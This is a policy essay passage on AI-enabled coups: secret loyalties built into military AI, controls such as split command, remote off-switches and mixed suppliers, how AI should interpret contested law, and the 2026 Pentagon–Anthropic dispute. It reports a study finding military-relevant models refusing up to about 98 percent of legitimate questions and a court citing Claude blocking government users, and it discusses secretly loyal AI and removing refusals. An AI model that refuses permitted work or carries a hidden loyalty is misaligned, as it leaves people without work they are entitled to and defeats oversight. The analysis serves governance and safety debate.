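In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and initially judged it too dangerous to release to the public. A plotter with such a model would need fewer skilled hackers to disrupt a government at a critical moment, so there would be fewer people who might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. This makes part of Box 3 more plausible. The model would be less help in gaining command of an army, however, and no country yet has the largely robotic force that the president in Box 3 takes over.

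Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to companies that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which let them repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Early access reduces the advantage that the president in Box 3 relies on, but it also lets a private company decide who can defend themselves first. By November 2026, Anthropic was selling the model underlying Mythos 5.2 to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos itself.

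### Davidson's 10 percent

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 percent, roughly the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He gave no time frame.

Davidson thought some of the conditions were fairly likely. He said a very small number of companies would probably build superintelligent AI, and their chief executives, who face few effective checks, would probably use it to gain somewhat more influence. He gave the example of Musk, who had changed the instructions for his company's chatbot, Grok, so that it promoted political views he liked. Davidson was less sure that an executive would go as far as building in a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work if he did. He suggested a chance of about 40 percent for each of the two uncertain steps, which gives 16 percent for both. If the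 other conditions together have a chance of about 60 percent, the result falls to about 10 percent.

Davidson wondered aloud whether his figure should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the president. If each route had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be about 29 percent. But the steps he described mostly concern a company executive who has to keep a secret, so they are little help in judging the army vignette, where the president publicly demands the robots' obedience.

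## Rules that would let military AI refuse, and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

The developers in the army vignette never decide whether the law or the head of state comes first. Davidson and colleagues would put the law first, so that military AI refuses illegal orders even when a commander insists they are legal. Before an army deployed such a system, many independent teams would test it in a very wide range of scenarios to find any in which it would help with a coup. The system would also alert independent parties if someone asked it to help with one.

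### Splitting command, and switching robots off

A robot might obey an illegal order despite its training, so Davidson and colleagues also want to limit how many robots one person can command. An army could keep its present chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of robots. A general could then direct a large force only through those officers. If each officer controlled 100 robots, a president who needed 10,000 would face much the same problem as Singh's plotters, because he would have to get his order past 100 officers, any of whom could refuse it or raise the alarm.

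Alternatively, large groups of robots could act together, but only after several people had approved the order. Bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This would suit a fast-moving war better than passing orders through 100 officers, but the president would have fewer people to win over. If five officials had to approve, he would need only five loyal ones, and Brooks's account of the dismissals in 2025 suggests he might get them by replacing officials who weren't loyal.

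Davidson and colleagues are less sure about banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Under such a ban, robots could fight abroad, but at home they could fight only foreign invaders or other AI systems. Human soldiers would have to deal with any human uprising. A robot could follow this rule without understanding constitutional law, but it would need to tell citizens from invaders, and a president could lie about that. The rule also would not stop robots from surrounding a parliament without firing, or from obeying an order to stay at base.

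Other proposals are meant to stop secret loyalties, though they would not help against open loyalty to a president. An army could buy its robots from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could corrupt enough of them for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers. On AXRP, Davidson suggested putting two companies' systems in the same robot, so that OpenAI's might control it while Anthropic's could shut it down. The companies' AI systems could also inspect each other for secret loyalties.

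Davidson and colleagues also want each autonomous weapon to have a remote off-switch under human control. The switch would be hard-coded, so it would work even if the robot's neural network, which learns its behaviour from training, responded unexpectedly to a coup. They do not specify who should hold the switch. A president who held it could turn off the robots defending the legislature and leave his own running. If the legislature held it, a foreign enemy who stole the codes could disarm the country.

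### When authorities disagree about the law

A rule that military AI must follow the law works well if a president orders robots to shoot a judge. It helps much less if the legislature votes to remove the president, he declares the vote illegal, and each side orders the army to arrest the other. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to train AI for cases like this and find a danger in each.

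If the robots interpreted their rules by trying to work out what the writers intended, as people often do with laws, the writers would have far too much power. An official could write rules that seemed harmless to every other reader while intending them to favour the president, and the robots would act on his unstated intention.

Developers could instead train the robots to predict how a committee would rule. Courts already do a similar job when they interpret the law. But if the robots always deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. If a supreme court announced today that it also held all legislative and executive power, the army would probably ignore it, but robots trained to defer to the court would obey it.

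Davidson and colleagues therefore prefer a version where the AI predicts what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith. On AXRP, Davidson proposed the same approach for the US Supreme Court. Filan thought "good faith" would be tricky to define, and Davidson replied that AI can work with vague standards, as people do. That seems right for a court that is plainly trying to seize power, but the approach helps less when honest judges would split five to four, because robots from different suppliers might predict different winners.

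The last option is to let the robots decide which reading of the text is reasonable. No author or committee would then control them, but they might act on an unforeseen loophole. Developers could train them to reject such loopholes as unreasonable, though Davidson and colleagues expect these judgements to get difficult quickly. This option would also help a leader who was looking for a legal argument the robots would accept.

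Davidson and colleagues do not choose among the three. They most firmly recommend spending enormous effort and computing power looking for difficult cases, including absurd and politically controversial ones, and testing both the written rules and the trained systems on them. This is good advice, but a government might not want to follow it, because it would have to write down in peacetime what its army should do if the president defied the courts, and the president would probably influence what it wrote.

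### Could AI follow the law too strictly?

Filan objected on AXRP that countries can be too stable. He argued that the United States exists because some of Britain's colonies broke away illegally, and that people in an authoritarian country might have good reason to do the same. He also doubted that the law is clear enough to follow strictly. He said he was only 90 percent sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force.

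Davidson partly agreed. He had assumed that AI sensibly trained on today's laws would leave people enough room to change them, perhaps including a legal way for a state to secede. Filan persuaded him that such training might lock in too much in practice. However, Davidson had not looked into how much good lawbreaking had done in mature democracies. Ideally, he said, AI would respond to a constitutional crisis by weighing everyone's interests wisely, without always following the letter of the law. But that would give robots even more discretion, which armies are already reluctant to allow.

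Filan's objection is stronger against robots that enforce the law than against robots that only refuse to break it. Robots that obey a lawful order to crush a secession help stop a state from seceding, which a refusal to attack a parliament does not do. If robots were banned from firing on citizens, crushing the secession would be left to human soldiers, who could still refuse.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower kind of legal obedience in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should strictly obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person it worked for within those limits, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their employers. They would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, as it already does on corporations. Developers would not need to translate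 statutes into computer code, because AI can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Limiting the rule to core laws would leave more room for the kind of change Filan wants to protect. But a fight between a president and a legislature is usually about those core laws, so the robots would still need some way to decide what the laws require.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic already gives its Claude models a rule against helping with a coup. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude, a kind of model spec, which is a document describing how an AI should behave that the developer uses in training. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose help a plotter needs, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse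 to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the person using it to account, and whether that person is acting openly. Anthropic also does not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on the law requiring them. This would matter if a robot army loyal only to the president turned out to be legal.

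But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company says it has trained specialised models that do not fully fit it, so the constitution does not settle how a version of Claude built for the military would behave. Anthropic also wants Claude to object openly and decline to take part, rather than take drastic action of its own. An army made up entirely of such systems would be useless to a plotter, but in a mixed army they might stand aside while the tenth loyal to him carried out the coup.

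An army might also remove a model's refusals. EdgeRunner AI, which builds AI for the military, examined this in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). Army and special forces veterans wrote questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, and the company tested 31 public models and three military ones on them. The highest refusal rate was about 98 percent. The company then altered a military model to suppress its refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by more than 60 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by only about 2 percent. Because the questions were legitimate, the test does not show whether any of the models would refuse an unlawful order. But it suggests that an army with its own copy of a model could remove its refusals with little loss of performance.

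### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who should decide what military AI may do. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept this term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

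Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, reports that Amodei had repeatedly raised concerns about unchecked government use of AI. In an interview that month with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that constitutional protections in the military depend on people who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons might not provide those protections. Davidson and colleagues share this fear. When Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, however, he put more weight on reliability, saying that current AI was not dependable enough for such weapons. More reliable AI would answer that objection but make the first one more serious, because a president planning a coup needs robots that reliably obey him.

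The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which it pointed out was illegal. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose without needing a supplier's permission. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would make later decisions than about what the military would do that year. "Any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is unclear. Filan and Davidson thought a robot army that obeyed only the president might be lawful, and if so, the Pentagon's wording would allow it.

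On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The Pentagon was also starting to use leading models tuned for the military, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

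These events expose a weakness in using contract terms as a remedy. Davidson and colleagues hoped that a power-hungry leader would find such terms hard to remove, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms by switching suppliers. Buying from several companies, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as a defence against secret loyalties, makes switching easier. One company's limits will not restrain a government for long unless competing companies insist on the same limits or the law requires them.

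The June memo could make a coup by a president easier and a coup by a company harder. A developer who discovered that the army's robots would obey illegal orders could not correct them without the government's approval. A company's chief executive also could not legally switch off the army's AI during his own coup, but the memo would do nothing about a secret loyalty he had built into the AI before delivery.

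### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. But it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, as punishment for refusing its terms.

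On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute between the two sides over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, and not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

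Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data. She said the law's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

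On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy AI that can refuse orders, because the case is about what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands.

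### Who should set the limits?

The majority on the appeals court thought the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company that can withdraw its AI in the middle of a war also has a great deal of power over national defence, which its executives could abuse. Two of the vignettes in "AI-Enabled Coups" give reason to worry about this, since they end with the head of an AI project or company in charge of the country.

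But a company that openly refuses to sell a product for certain uses does not control the army, because the government can buy from someone else, as it did in this dispute. The president is a poor choice to decide alone whether military AI should be able to refuse the president's orders. Davidson and colleagues want contracts to give both the government and the developer bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects. That seems better than leaving the decision to either of them alone, but it works only if the government cannot easily find a supplier that will agree to more.

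Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with new rules for autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise the weapons, take manual control and stop them. The military would have to record how the weapons chose their targets, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

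Some of these rules resemble what Davidson and colleagues propose, especially the requirement that people be able to stop a weapon. But the committee was mainly concerned with keeping humans in charge, and in the army vignette a human is in charge throughout. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an officer loyal to the president could supply. It would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which could make seizing control of them easier or harder, depending on how many people had to approve its orders. The Arms Control Association quotes a list of rules that the weapons must obey, which includes international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy but does not mention the Constitution.
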